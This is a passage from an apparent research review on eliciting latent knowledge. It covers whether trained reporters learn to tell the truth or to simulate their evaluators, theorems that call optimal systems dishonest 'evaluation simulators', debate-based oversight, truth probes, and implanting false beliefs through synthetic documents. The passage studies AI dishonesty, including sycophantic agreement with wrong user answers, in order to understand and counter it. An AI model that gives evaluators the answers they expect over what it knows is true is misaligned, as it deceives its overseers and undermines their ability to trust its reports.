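Friedl and colleagues formalise the problem with causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram is a Bayes net with two more kinds of variable, one for a system's decisions and one for the utility that training rewards. Arrows into a decision show what the system can observe when it makes that decision.

For a reporter, the diagram contains a fact $Y$, some measurements that depend on it, and the system's answer $D$ to a question about $Y$. An evaluator forms a best guess about $Y$ from what they can observe. The utility is 1 if $D$ matches this guess and 0 otherwise. The utility can't depend directly on $Y$ unless the evaluator observes $Y$, because nobody can use a fact they don't know to reward an answer.

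In this notation, the answer $D=y$ is truthful if $Y=y$, and honest if no other value of $Y$ is more probable under the system's own model. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, he is honest but not truthful when he repeats one of their errors. He is also honest but not truthful if he wrongly suspects them of taking bribes and overrules a correct call. For a sufficiently capable system whose observations settle the answer, honest and truthful answers are the same, so a reward for true answers would also reward honest ones, but the actual reward depends on the evaluator's opinion.

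In another of the paper's examples, a system learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Even if the engineer labels every training example correctly, the labels fit two policies equally well: saying whether the code is correct, and saying what the engineer would conclude. The policies give different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system observes, the evaluator's most probable answer differs from the most probable truth. If there are learnable mistakes, every system that performs optimally in training is dishonest and is what the paper calls an "evaluation simulator". This is because the system is rewarded for matching the evaluator, so an optimal system gives the evaluator's most probable answer even where it differs from the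 most probable truth.

The theorem holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility if the best policy depends on how the facts of the world are distributed and the answer does not influence anything else that affects the reward. The second condition excludes systems whose answers change what the evaluator sees. The system's model also has to contain the same variables as the world, and the evaluator has to reason from a correct model, which Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic.

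This definition of a learnable mistake is stricter than the one in the bit example. If 30% of graders are wrong about some question, and nothing indicates which ones, their most likely answer is still the true one, so the theorem doesn't apply. A simulator would predict their labels better than a translator that expected fewer mistakes, but both would rate the true answer as more likely. The theorem does apply if 75% of graders are wrong, as they might be about sugar.

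The proof also establishes less about new situations than the term "evaluation simulator" suggests. It shows that an optimal system repeats the evaluator's mistakes on the training questions. The translator with a 500-bit correction does that too, but it could still answer honestly where the evaluator would make mistakes that never came up in training.

Theorem 5.2 is the earlier result about evaluators who are right throughout training but not everywhere. According to the theorem, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable systems may produce the simulator. By the paper's definition, a strategy is indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem's conclusion about what might happen is therefore based on what the developers don't know.

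The exception to Theorem 5.2 is a method that developers know has an inductive bias towards honesty, because such a method is not indifferent. Christiano and colleagues considered penalties meant to create such a bias. Theorem 5.1 has no such exception, since it covers every optimal system. Where mistakes are learnable, a bias can help only by stopping the system from fitting the labels as well as possible, as simplicity does for the translator before the crossover at 111,000 labels.

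Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. Their proofs don't require a system to have goals in the world, but they do require training that scores its answers against an evaluator's judgment. How far the results apply to Scientist AI therefore depends on whether its training includes such an evaluator.

### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues set mistakes in the data aside for most of their report, partly because the simulator could win even with perfect labels. They also expected that a method that favoured the translator on perfect labels would still favour it if the labels contained a few mistakes. In the example, the translator's advantage on perfect labels is 9,000 bits. That is enough to offset about 1,100 mistakes in 111,000 labels, but only about 400 in a billion, because each mistake adds more bits to the translator's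 total when mistakes are rarer. A reporter that learns from fewer labels can therefore tolerate a higher rate of mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher cited in the report, saw the data as the more serious obstacle for very powerful systems, since the best predictor of the labels a person enters will always take that person into account.

The simplest fix is to train only on questions that people can answer reliably, such as those about simple plans for the SmartVault. This makes premise 1 true again, but it removes every example that could favour the translator, so the outcome depends on what is easiest for the network to learn.

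In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of generalization. They trained a probe on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to choose which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. In some versions, a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. When such a feature was more prominent to the model than truth, neither this probe nor any method that used no labels did reliably well. On statements from a fact-checking website, most methods picked up political leaning more readily than accuracy. The model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and old, but the result fits the image experiments, in which networks relied too much on the features that were easiest to extract.

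Another remedy is for trainers to generate an alternative to the reporter's answer and penalize the original only if it is unambiguously worse, rather than reward the reporter for matching a person's answer. Differences in wording and questions on which people are unsure then stop mattering. But few answers are unambiguously worse than another. For example, a reporter that gave the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the room has not clearly made a mistake if the diamond stays. Christiano and colleagues think trainers could get around this by drawing many samples from the reporter's predictions. They would also train an AI critic to point out how a confident judgment might be wrong.

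The remaining mistakes are ones that people make confidently and stick to after hearing objections. For example, parents who have watched their own children at birthday parties may be very sure that sugar makes children hyperactive. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors even under protocols designed to help people check the work of more capable systems.

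Trainers could also look for the labels that lead the reporter to learn simulation instead of translation. If there are only a few, Christiano and colleagues expect them to stand out by their influence on the reporter, so that people can recheck or discard them. A similar method from Li, Fan and colleagues compares the pattern of weight changes that each label would produce with the typical pattern for every class, and flags the label if another class fits better. In networks that had already fitted the wrong labels, it found 31 to 72% of them, and at least 94% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Retraining without the flagged examples raised accuracy by 11.5 points on average.

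But on a dataset with 100 classes, it found 54% of the human mistakes that confused unrelated classes and only 28% of those that confused similar ones. Shared misconceptions should be even harder to find, because the method learns what is typical of a class from the labels. If most of the labels contain the same mistake, the correct ones will look unusual.

### Better evaluators

Christiano's two-headed proposal adds examples in which a more careful labelling process corrects a simpler one, so the translator fits the labels better than a simulator of the ordinary labellers. If corrections affect 1% of the labels, that simulator loses 0.081 bits per label, and a translator that is 9,000 bits longer overtakes it after about 111,000 labels. However, a simulator of the careful process still fits every label, and in Christiano's figures it was only 1,000 bits longer than the simulator of the ordinary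 labellers. More corrections make the remaining mistakes rarer, but even the best available labelling process always makes some mistakes that nothing corrects.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) instead tell the model during training how good its evaluator is, then ask it to answer for a better one. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned a reward that varied between examples, and the prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who could not be swayed, a kind the model had never seen in training. The rate of false agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions, although three of the nine runs failed to overcome the original model's tendency to agree.

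Here the model still simulates an evaluator, but a better one. The task was favourable because correcting the user already scored higher than agreeing for half the range of rewards in training, so the model only had to continue a pattern. An evaluator who knows things that no person knows would be much further from anything in the training data.

A protocol can also allow for mistakes that nobody has located. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 proposal from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), concerns debates in which one AI system, Alice, argues for a claim and another, Bob, argues against it, while people answer smaller questions. Asking enough questions averages out random human errors. To handle systematic errors, the proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, and lets Bob overwrite their answers on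 any set of questions up to that size. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds whichever fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers is wrong.

One weakness acknowledged in the proposal is that $\varepsilon$ might be small for the questions people normally meet but large for the strange ones that skilled debaters would ask. A commenter adds that the answers relevant to any one claim may be a tiny fraction of all answers, so Bob could overwrite all the relevant ones and defeat even a true claim, which would make the protocol safe but not very useful.

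### Where the fit is equal

Popular mistakes count against a truth variable when training a reporter, but not when pretraining on text. A reporter gives one answer to each question, so it can't give both the truth and the human answer when they differ. A predictor has to forecast what people write, including false sentences about sugar. It can forecast those sentences just as well with a truth variable as without one, because it also models who says what.

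| Setting | What competes | Is the fit equal? | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut experiments | Two features of a picture, such as a digit and a photograph | Yes if each feature always gives the label; no if one is less reliable | Simplicity and ease of extraction if the fit is equal; otherwise, with enough data, the more predictive feature |
| Reporters trained on labels | A direct translator and a human simulator | Only if people make no mistakes that a model can predict | Inductive bias if the fit is equal; otherwise, enough labels favour copying the mistakes |
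| Pretraining on text | An assertion model with and without a truth variable | Yes if popular belief explains the text equally well; no if independent measurements depend on the truth | Whether the variable saves more bits on the text than it adds to the model |

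## What small models learn from text that contradicts itself

Whether a truth variable saves more bits than it adds depends on the text. Researchers can't control what people write about sugar on the web, but they can train a small model from scratch using only text they write themselves. They decide what counts as true, how often the text contains errors and whether those errors are consistent with one another. After training, they check which answers the model assigns high probability to, or whether it represents truth internally.

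The largest set of these experiments comes from Krestnikov (2026), who trained language models on right and wrong solutions to maths problems. The first version of the paper, *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, concluded that models prefer right answers more strongly when the errors are harder to compress. Krestnikov later found that this pattern came mostly from the original method of measuring preference, and withdrew the conclusion in the current version, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*.

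### Random and coherent errors

In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears once with a right solution and once with a wrong one, and neither is labeled. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. A random error is a slip in one step, so the wrong answer might be 2x + 11 or any of several others. A coherent error follows the same false rule every time, such as multiplying only the first term in the brackets. That rule turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5, so the wrong answer is always 2x + 5.

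Comparing the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer overstates a model's preference for right answers when there are many possible errors. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The right answer is ten times as likely as any single wrong answer, even though it is no more likely than the wrong answers combined.

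Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced for a problem, and compared the right answer with all of them together:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p(\text{right})}{p(\text{right}) + \sum_i p(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

Half of the solutions to each problem are right, so a model that only matches frequencies assigns a 50% probability to the right answer, no matter how many different wrong answers make up the other half.

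With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters (trainable weights) gave the right answer a 59.0% share. In a second corpus, where each problem appears with either a right or a wrong solution but not both, the share was 59.4%. The preference looked much stronger when the right answer was compared with only one wrong answer. On the main corpus, the right answer was more probable in 87.4% of these pairs.

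Smaller models on the main corpus had shares below 50%, down to 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters. This doesn't mean that they prefer mistakes, because being bad at maths could hide a small preference for right answers. In a related test, a model of that size trained only on right solutions still put about 36% of the probability on wrong answers, presumably for this reason. On the second corpus, the preference for right answers appeared from 12 million parameters.

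With the coherent false rule, the right answer's share was between 43.5 and 48.8%. Most of the shortfall seems to come from length. The false rule's solutions were 0.58 characters shorter on average, and an imperfect model loses less probability on a shorter string because it has fewer characters to predict. When both solutions were equally long, the share was 46.7 to 49.3% on the main corpus and 49.3 to 49.9% on the second, so the models gave a consistent false rule about as much probability as the true one. They didn't filter out consistent errors in ordinary text either. After training on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had their names systematically swapped, they picked the true version in only 46 to 49% of pairs.

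Popular misconceptions resemble the coherent rule more than random errors, because people who are wrong about sugar nearly all give the same wrong answer. A misconception can also be the majority view. When 60% of the solutions in the second corpus followed the false rule, a small model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. When 80% of the solutions followed it, the model preferred the false answer in 90% of pairs. Each pair includes only one wrong answer, but the false rule gives only one, so these percentages don't overstate the model's preference.

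Random errors had less influence than their frequency would predict, even when they outnumbered right answers. With four different wrong solutions for every right one, a model that matched frequencies would give the right answer 20% of the time. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1% of the time, or 31.4% on problems where the solutions had equal lengths.

It is less clear why the right answer gets a higher probability than its frequency. Giving it exactly half would produce the lowest loss on the main corpus, so training doesn't reward the extra nine points. They may reflect a bias towards the system that is easier to learn, or come partly from the measure, which ignores probability given to answers outside the list. A network that has learned only roughly which random errors can occur will give some probability to errors the generator never makes. This raises the right answer's share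 even if the network has no preference for it. Krestnikov checked the measure on models trained only on right solutions, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out a bias in models trained on contradictory ones.

When models with 86 million parameters wrote solutions, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with coherent errors. This comparison has a similar weakness. A model that writes its most probable answer can get a problem right simply because the wrong answers split the rest of the probability.

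### Errors that a model can predict

Another experiment varied how easily a model could predict the corpus's wrong answers. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the right answer plus an offset from a fixed table of ten. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the offset. Harder versions used the sum of two or three last digits. In the hardest version, which had no table, the offset depended on all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned the rule.

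These are the right answer's shares at 474 million parameters, on new problems with solutions of equal length:

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Right answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From all the numbers in the problem | 54.8% |
| From three digits | 48.8% |
| From two digits | 49.2% |
| From one digit | 43.4% |
| The same false rule every time | 49.9% |

The right answer's share was highest when the model could not predict the error. The difference was about as large at 3.08 billion parameters, where the share was 56.6% with random errors and 43.7% with errors chosen by one digit.

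The right answer had about 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selected, so the 43.4% does not show that the model favoured the false system. Together, the two figures imply that roughly 43% of the probability went to the right answer, a quarter to the selected wrong answer and a third to wrong answers that the corpus would not have used for that problem. The model had evidently only partly learned which error the digit selected. The low share could reflect a stronger influence from the false system or less confidence in the right answer, and Krestnikov could not tell which. The corpora also used different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at the underlying maths.

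### Two failed tests of description length

The first version explained the preference for right answers by description length. Random errors take many bits to describe, while a coherent false rule takes about as few as the true one. If this is the cause, making the false system longer to describe should gradually increase the right answer's share. Krestnikov tested this prediction in two ways.

One test used more false rules. The false rule for each problem was picked at random from up to ten, so describing the wrong answers required both the rules and a record of which one applied to each problem. In comparisons with a single wrong answer, the preference for the right answer rose from 46.6% with one rule to 88.3% with ten, but the right answer's share of the total probability fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. Ten rules divide the wrong answers' half of the probability into ten small parts, so the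 right answer wins more comparisons without becoming more probable.

The other test kept one rule but increased the number of constants it had to store from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. At 86 million parameters, the right answer got 55.6, 60.7, 67.2 and 71.8% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer actually used. Compared with all possible wrong answers, it got 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3%. The models learned the longer tables of constants less well. Wrong answers still got nearly half the probability in total, but it was spread over more of them, so each one was again less probable.

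The 55.6% for the rule with one constant is an exception to the finding that a single false rule does as well as the truth. The right answer's share was above 50% at all four model sizes, and as high as 63% in the smaller models. This rule works differently from the other coherent errors, but Krestnikov doesn't know which of its properties matters. So we can't conclude that networks learn every consistent false rule as readily as the truth.

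Marty and colleagues could predict which feature an image classifier would use from an estimate of description length, but description length failed as a predictor here. Their features competed to predict the same label, and a network could use one and ignore the others. The maths corpus instead contains both right and wrong solutions to the same problems, so neither system fits it alone and a good model has to learn both. The failed tests therefore provide little evidence about premise 3, which says that training selects the simpler of two models that *each* fit the data. They do show that a longer description is not enough to make a false system less probable.

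### When telling true from false lowers the loss

A model might represent which answer is true even if it gives the true and false answers equal probability. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studies when a small transformer learns to do this.

Each training example has four parts: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. An example might be "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". There are 512 subjects, each with one correct attribute. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise, the experimenters draw both at random from the 512 possible attributes. So if the first attribute is wrong, the second is probably wrong too.

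Suppose $\rho$ is 0.99 and a network has memorized all the correct attributes. If it ignores the first half, it must assign a 1% probability to the second attribute being random. When the attribute is random, the network needs 6.6 bits to encode that fact, plus nine bits to specify which of the 512 it is. A network that detects the error in the first half needs only the nine bits. It also saves a tiny amount on true examples, because it no longer has to allow for an error. With many possible attributes, the average saving per example is the entropy of a coin that lands on "true" with probability $\rho$. This is one bit if half of the examples are true, 0.72 bits if 80% are, and 0.08 bits if 99% are. It is zero if all of them are true, or if the truth of one statement is unrelated to the truth of the next. Telling true from false therefore lowers the loss when some of the text is false and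 false statements tend to occur together.

In the main experiment, a one-layer network with $\rho$ at 0.99 memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches. At that point it predicted them just as confidently after a false statement as after a true one. After about 7,500 batches, or around a million examples, a linear probe suddenly became able to separate true from false examples. At about the same time, the network began to lower the probability of the correct attribute after a false statement. Training on a larger share of true examples delayed this change, but it still happened when only one example in a thousand was false. In the networks whose weights were all trainable, it did not happen when every example was true.

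The network distinguishes true statements from false ones by comparing the attribute it has memorized with the one in the text. In a simplified version that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed, the two partly cancel if they match, which leaves a shorter vector than if they differ. A normalization step then rescales every vector to the same length. This amplifies what is left of the shorter vectors, including the prediction for the next attribute, so the network is more confident after a true statement. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without this step, no linear probe can separate true from false examples at the position of the first attribute.

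Somewhat larger networks also memorized the facts first and separated true from false later when trained on pairs of English sentences about one kind of fact at a time, such as where people work. The two sentences in each pair were either both true or both false.

The networks learn the difference because the experimenters made false statements occur together. Evidence that this happens in ordinary text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled 2.1% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an event can count as false in an accurate sentence, such as one reporting that a strike did *not* take place. Even at face value, the figures imply that knowing one event's label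 reduces uncertainty about another's by only about 0.0003 bits. The effect could add up over a long article, and it may be larger on the web as a whole, where some sites are far less reliable than others.

Large models respond to false context. Ravfogel and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's probability for the correct ending of a statement was lower by a factor of 4.55 when the two sentences before it were false instead of true. In Pythia-6.9B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training, memorization also rose quickly at first, while the difference in confidence after true and false context kept growing for longer. However, the two stages overlapped, and normalization did not seem to produce the separation. Progress can also reverse. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo3 repeatedly switched during training between judging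 what is true and judging what sounds true.

In these experiments, the "true" attribute is the one that the training data most often gives for a subject. Random errors are spread over 512 attributes, so the correct one is the most common by far. If most examples about a subject gave the same wrong attribute, the network would presumably memorize that one and treat the correct attribute as the error. A network trained this way on the web could learn that sugar makes children hyperactive, and then treat an article's denial of this as evidence that its other claims are false. The hidden variable that these networks learn is therefore the popular-belief variable rather than the truth variable. It represents whether a text agrees with what most texts say, which is useful for predicting text.

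### Reliable and unreliable speakers

False statements may occur together because the same people make them. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that language models learn to recognise groups of reliable and unreliable sources, or personas, from features such as style and shared beliefs.

To test this, they trained a four-layer transformer on equations, each labelled with the speaker who produced it. The equations used invented operators, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so combining 3 and 2 would give 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. In one corpus, two speakers used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In another, each speaker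 was reliable about a different set of operators, so no speaker was consistently reliable.

Joshi and colleagues then trained a probe on half of the operators to predict whether the model's next answer would be true, and tested it on the other half. The probe did better when the corpus included a group of reliable speakers. They also trained the model on a similar corpus in which some speakers used only three of the four operators. With a reliable group in the corpus, the model predicted that a speaker who was right about those three would also be right about the fourth. Without one, it predicted that the speaker would be wrong, because the most similar speaker in the corpus was wrong about that operator.

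Grouping the speakers makes them simpler to describe. With four speakers and 20 operators, a model without groups has to learn 80 habits, one for each speaker and operator, while a model with groups only has to learn which group each speaker belongs to and what each group means by each operator. The saving here is in the length of the model, whereas in the experiment of Ravfogel and colleagues it was in the encoding of the text.

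However, the experimenters chose at random which meaning of an operator was true. In the corpus with two speakers on each side, swapping the words "true" and "false" throughout would leave the data essentially unchanged. Nothing in the equations shows which group is right, so the model can learn only that there are two groups and who is in each. An assertion model that tracks who says what could learn this equally well.

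Joshi and colleagues also probed the model for the answers themselves. Just before the model answered, one probe could recover the true answer in 92 to 100% of cases and another the false answer in 79 to 96%, depending on the speaker. Probes for the result of an unrelated operation succeeded in only 24 to 48% of cases. The model apparently works out both answers and then picks the one that fits the speaker. If larger models do the same, a model that gives a wrong answer about sugar may still have worked out the right one, and a reporter would only have to learn which of the two to read out.

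Joshi and colleagues found some evidence of this in Alpaca, an early chatbot model. Training it on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 31.7% to 58.0%, as judged by people. They point out that "no" is often the right answer in this test, so Alpaca may partly have learned to say no. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share rose from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error.

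Joshi and colleagues made true and false answers to their equations equally easy to compute, so their results don't show whether truth is simpler than falsehood, or whether true answers are easier to model in real text. Krestnikov's work on coherent errors gives a partial answer for school maths, where a false rule about as simple as the true one usually did about as well.

### Giving a network reason to represent what is true

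A network needs some evidence besides assertions to learn which of two consistent systems is true. Krestnikov added verification steps to the problems with coherent errors, so that the false rule's results had consequences elsewhere in the text. At 3.5 million parameters, the models preferred the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 47.2% without the checks. At 86 million, the figures were 60.5% and 51.4%. Krestnikov did not measure the right answer's share against all possible wrong answers in this experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But we would expect such an effect if independent measurements help a model separate truth from popular error.

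Some evidence suggests that small networks can also infer a hidden cause from its effects. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained transformers with 4,051 parameters on groups of three symbols, one for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. Each effect matched the cause 70, 80 or 90% of the time, depending on the set of symbols. For one set, the networks never learned from examples in which the cause came last. They could still estimate the cause in those examples, less accurately than elsewhere but much better than a random baseline. Mohammadpour and Franke also found a quantity inside the networks that tracked how probable each value of the cause was. Changing it shifted the predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

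A truth variable would have to do something close to this, with the truth of a claim as the cause and two people's reports as the effects. But the task was much easier than learning from testimony, because much of the training data included the cause itself, and the two effects had no other common cause, such as popular belief, that could explain why they agreed.

None of these experiments distinguishes a network that represents "people say X" from one that represents "X is true and people report it". Krestnikov measured how probable the answers were, while Ravfogel et al. and Joshi et al. found variables that could stand for majority agreement or group membership. A more direct test would use text about thousands of invented claims. Named sources would repeat the popular belief about each claim, which would be wrong about a fifth of the time, and some passages would report measurements that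 depend on the facts. A truth variable saves bits only when a claim has at least two measurements, so experimenters could vary the number of measurements per claim and use probes to find out when, if ever, a network begins to represent the truth separately on claims that its sources get wrong.

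## Whether large language models keep truth apart from what someone believes

Large language models learn from text that researchers didn't write, so researchers pick claims that people get wrong, or put a mistaken speaker into the prompt, and then examine the model's answers or internal activity. Most of these studies test whether a model separates the truth from what one particular speaker believes. Truth-assertion collapse is about what people in general say, so for each result we also need to ask whether a network that tracked only popular belief would have produced it.

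### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote the first 437 by trying candidate questions on GPT-3 and dropping most of those it got right. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models usually did worse. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a similar model with 125 million.

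We would expect this trend if models that predict text better also repeat its misconceptions better, but it did not last. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model four times as large but trained on much less text. With no examples in the prompt, Chinchilla got 43.6% of the multiple-choice questions right and Gopher got 29.5%. They concluded that modelling the training text better could be enough to improve the score. This result doesn't count against collapse, because an assertion model that has read more will be better at predicting when a correction comes next.

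Scores on the original multiple-choice version are no longer very informative about current models. Turner and Kurzeja (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6%, well above GPT-4's score, using only the answer options. One clue is that the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial. This clue is hard to remove because adding a denial to a false answer can make it true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) illustrates the problem with "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" in its instructions for writing false answers, which tell the writer to negate something other than the myth.

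Even a perfect score on a version without such clues would not rule out collapse, because somebody has published the correct answer to every question. Most of the other evidence therefore comes from examining the network's internals.

### One speaker's belief and reality

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then tested whether probes could still find the correct answer when the model gave Bob's answer.

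They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks everything backwards scores 0. The best probe closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. A model that gives Bob's wrong sum can therefore still contain the right one, which probes can read most easily in the middle layers. But the right sum is also the one nearly everybody writes, so a probe for the usual answer would have done just as well.

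Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for the mechanism that keeps a character's belief apart from the facts. A typical prompt says that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. The model then completes a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the cup itself. The researchers copied a small part of the model's activity from one prompt into another and checked how the answer changed.

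One part of the mechanism stores the colour. The researchers located it using questions about belief, but copying it from one prompt to another changed answers about reality almost as strongly, with 89 to 95% of the effect carrying over. The stored colour therefore has no label marking it as a belief or a fact. A separate part, at the position of the question, selects which colour the model reports. Copying that part switches the answer from the colour Anna believes to the real one, without bringing in a colour from the other prompt. The mechanism appeared in three families of models with about 7 billion parameters. Models with 3 billion parameters failed a related test that required working out a character's belief from what the character had seen.

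Popular belief can't explain this result, because there is no popular belief about Anna's cup. But the statement that the cup is really red is also the narrator's assertion. A model that tracks only who says what could pass the test if it had learned that the narrator's statements take priority over Anna's beliefs. The experiment shows that models can represent "Anna thinks X" separately from X, but it doesn't show what they use this ability for when no narrator supplies the facts.

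Models don't always apply the distinction well. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on stories in which a character does or doesn't know where something is. The best models got 74.5% right, compared with about 82.7% for people. Uninformative reports of what people do can also influence a model. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, and that people had chosen, for example, 12 units of one over 11 of the other. Anyone would make that choice, so it reveals no preference between the currencies, but both models then favoured the one people had chosen. This is evidence about older models' answers, not about what they represent. Still, it suggests that having separate variables for the facts and for people's views doesn't stop those views from influencing the answer.

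When a model plays a character, the character's beliefs can conflict with the model's own usual answers. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compared false statements that each of 15 historical characters would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, with false statements the character would have rejected. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers raised the probe scores of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05, on a scale where ordinary false statements score 0 and true ones score 1. When the experimenters challenged one of these claims, the model defended it 14% of the time, and often retracted it while staying in character.

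Heavier character training, which included the character's reflections on itself, raised the scores by 0.12 and made the model defend the claims 62% of the time. Fine-tuning on harmful advice, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas, raised scores by 0.28 for false statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities. So a prompt or light training mostly changes what the model says, while heavier training can also change whatever the probe measures.

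### Truth or what most texts say

Researchers disagree about what truth probes measure. The probes are usually trained on statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means or which symbol stands for an element. Nearly everyone who writes about these things gets them right, so a probe that detects what is commonly asserted could score as well as one that detects what is true.

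Some experiments rule out a cruder version of this objection, that probes respond to words that often appear together. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple statements in a network's early layers sort negated statements backwards, as if "Paris is not in France" were true because it mentions both Paris and France. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers sort them correctly. Word association can't explain that, but popular belief can, since people who say that Paris is in France would also say that "Paris is not in France" is false.

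Probes might instead respond to how likely the text is. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, along with several examples of such answers, so that the model expected the next answer to be false too. Probes trained on plain true and false statements still ranked the true answer higher nearly every time, with an AUROC of 0.98 or more. A probe trained on the contrast between honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.40, so it was following something closer to likelihood. Changing the prompt doesn't change what people assert across all the text the model has read, so this control can't rule out that probes respond to that instead of truth.

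The historical characters provide a better control, because many people once believed in the aether. If a probe responded to how often people have ever asserted a claim, it should score such beliefs well above false claims on the same topics that people of the time rejected. On Llama, the two kinds of claim had similar scores, although taking on a character raised the scores of the believed ones slightly more. However, people now write about the aether mainly to explain that it doesn't exist, so a probe that tracked what people write today would also give it a low score.

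Misconceptions that people still hold are a harder test. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained probes on labelled answers to TruthfulQA questions. LLaMA 7B often repeated the misconceptions, but the best probe, which used a single component of the model, classified 83.3% of held-out examples correctly. When they shifted the activity of Alpaca, a chatbot built on LLaMA, in the directions the probes had found, its share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

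A probe for the majority's opinion would not do this, so the model seems to have a signal for something else that it doesn't fully use in its answers. We would expect this pattern from collapse in the reporter. But the signal could stand for what people who correct misconceptions say, since the training text includes their corrections too. Some of the probe's accuracy may also come from the wording of TruthfulQA's answers, which the decision tree exploited.

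*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logical inferences and facts within stories, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others. The sentence about Frodo is true only because of what Tolkien wrote, so the probes could be detecting agreement with the texts people rely on for a subject, which would apply equally to Frodo and to the boiling point of water. The model could also have a broad concept of truth that covers both, as people do when they call the sentence about Frodo true.

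Experimenters can also change what a model reads about a claim without changing the facts. *Believe It or Not* (2025) did this by implanting false claims, either through the prompt or by fine-tuning on synthetic documents that presented them as true. According to standard truth probes, the model's representations of the implanted claims became more similar to those of known truths than to those of known falsehoods, while its representations of the correct versions moved towards those of the false claims. The implanted beliefs were no shallower in larger models than in smaller ones.

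A probe that detects how commonly a claim is asserted would behave this way, and so would a truth variable in a model that treated the documents as reliable. The two explanations predict different results for claims that conflict with a lot of other knowledge. The number of times a claim is asserted doesn't depend on other claims, whereas a model of the facts should be harder to change when a claim doesn't fit. Implanted claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were more brittle, which is some evidence for a model of the facts. A stronger test would implant the same claim through sources that the model has learned to treat as unreliable, or alongside measurements that contradict it. If the probe's score rose equally in every case, the probe would be tracking how often the claim was asserted.

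I think large models represent something other than what most people say, but nobody has yet distinguished this from what is written in the more reliable texts. The difference matters for errors that no text has corrected.

### Whether training finds the signal

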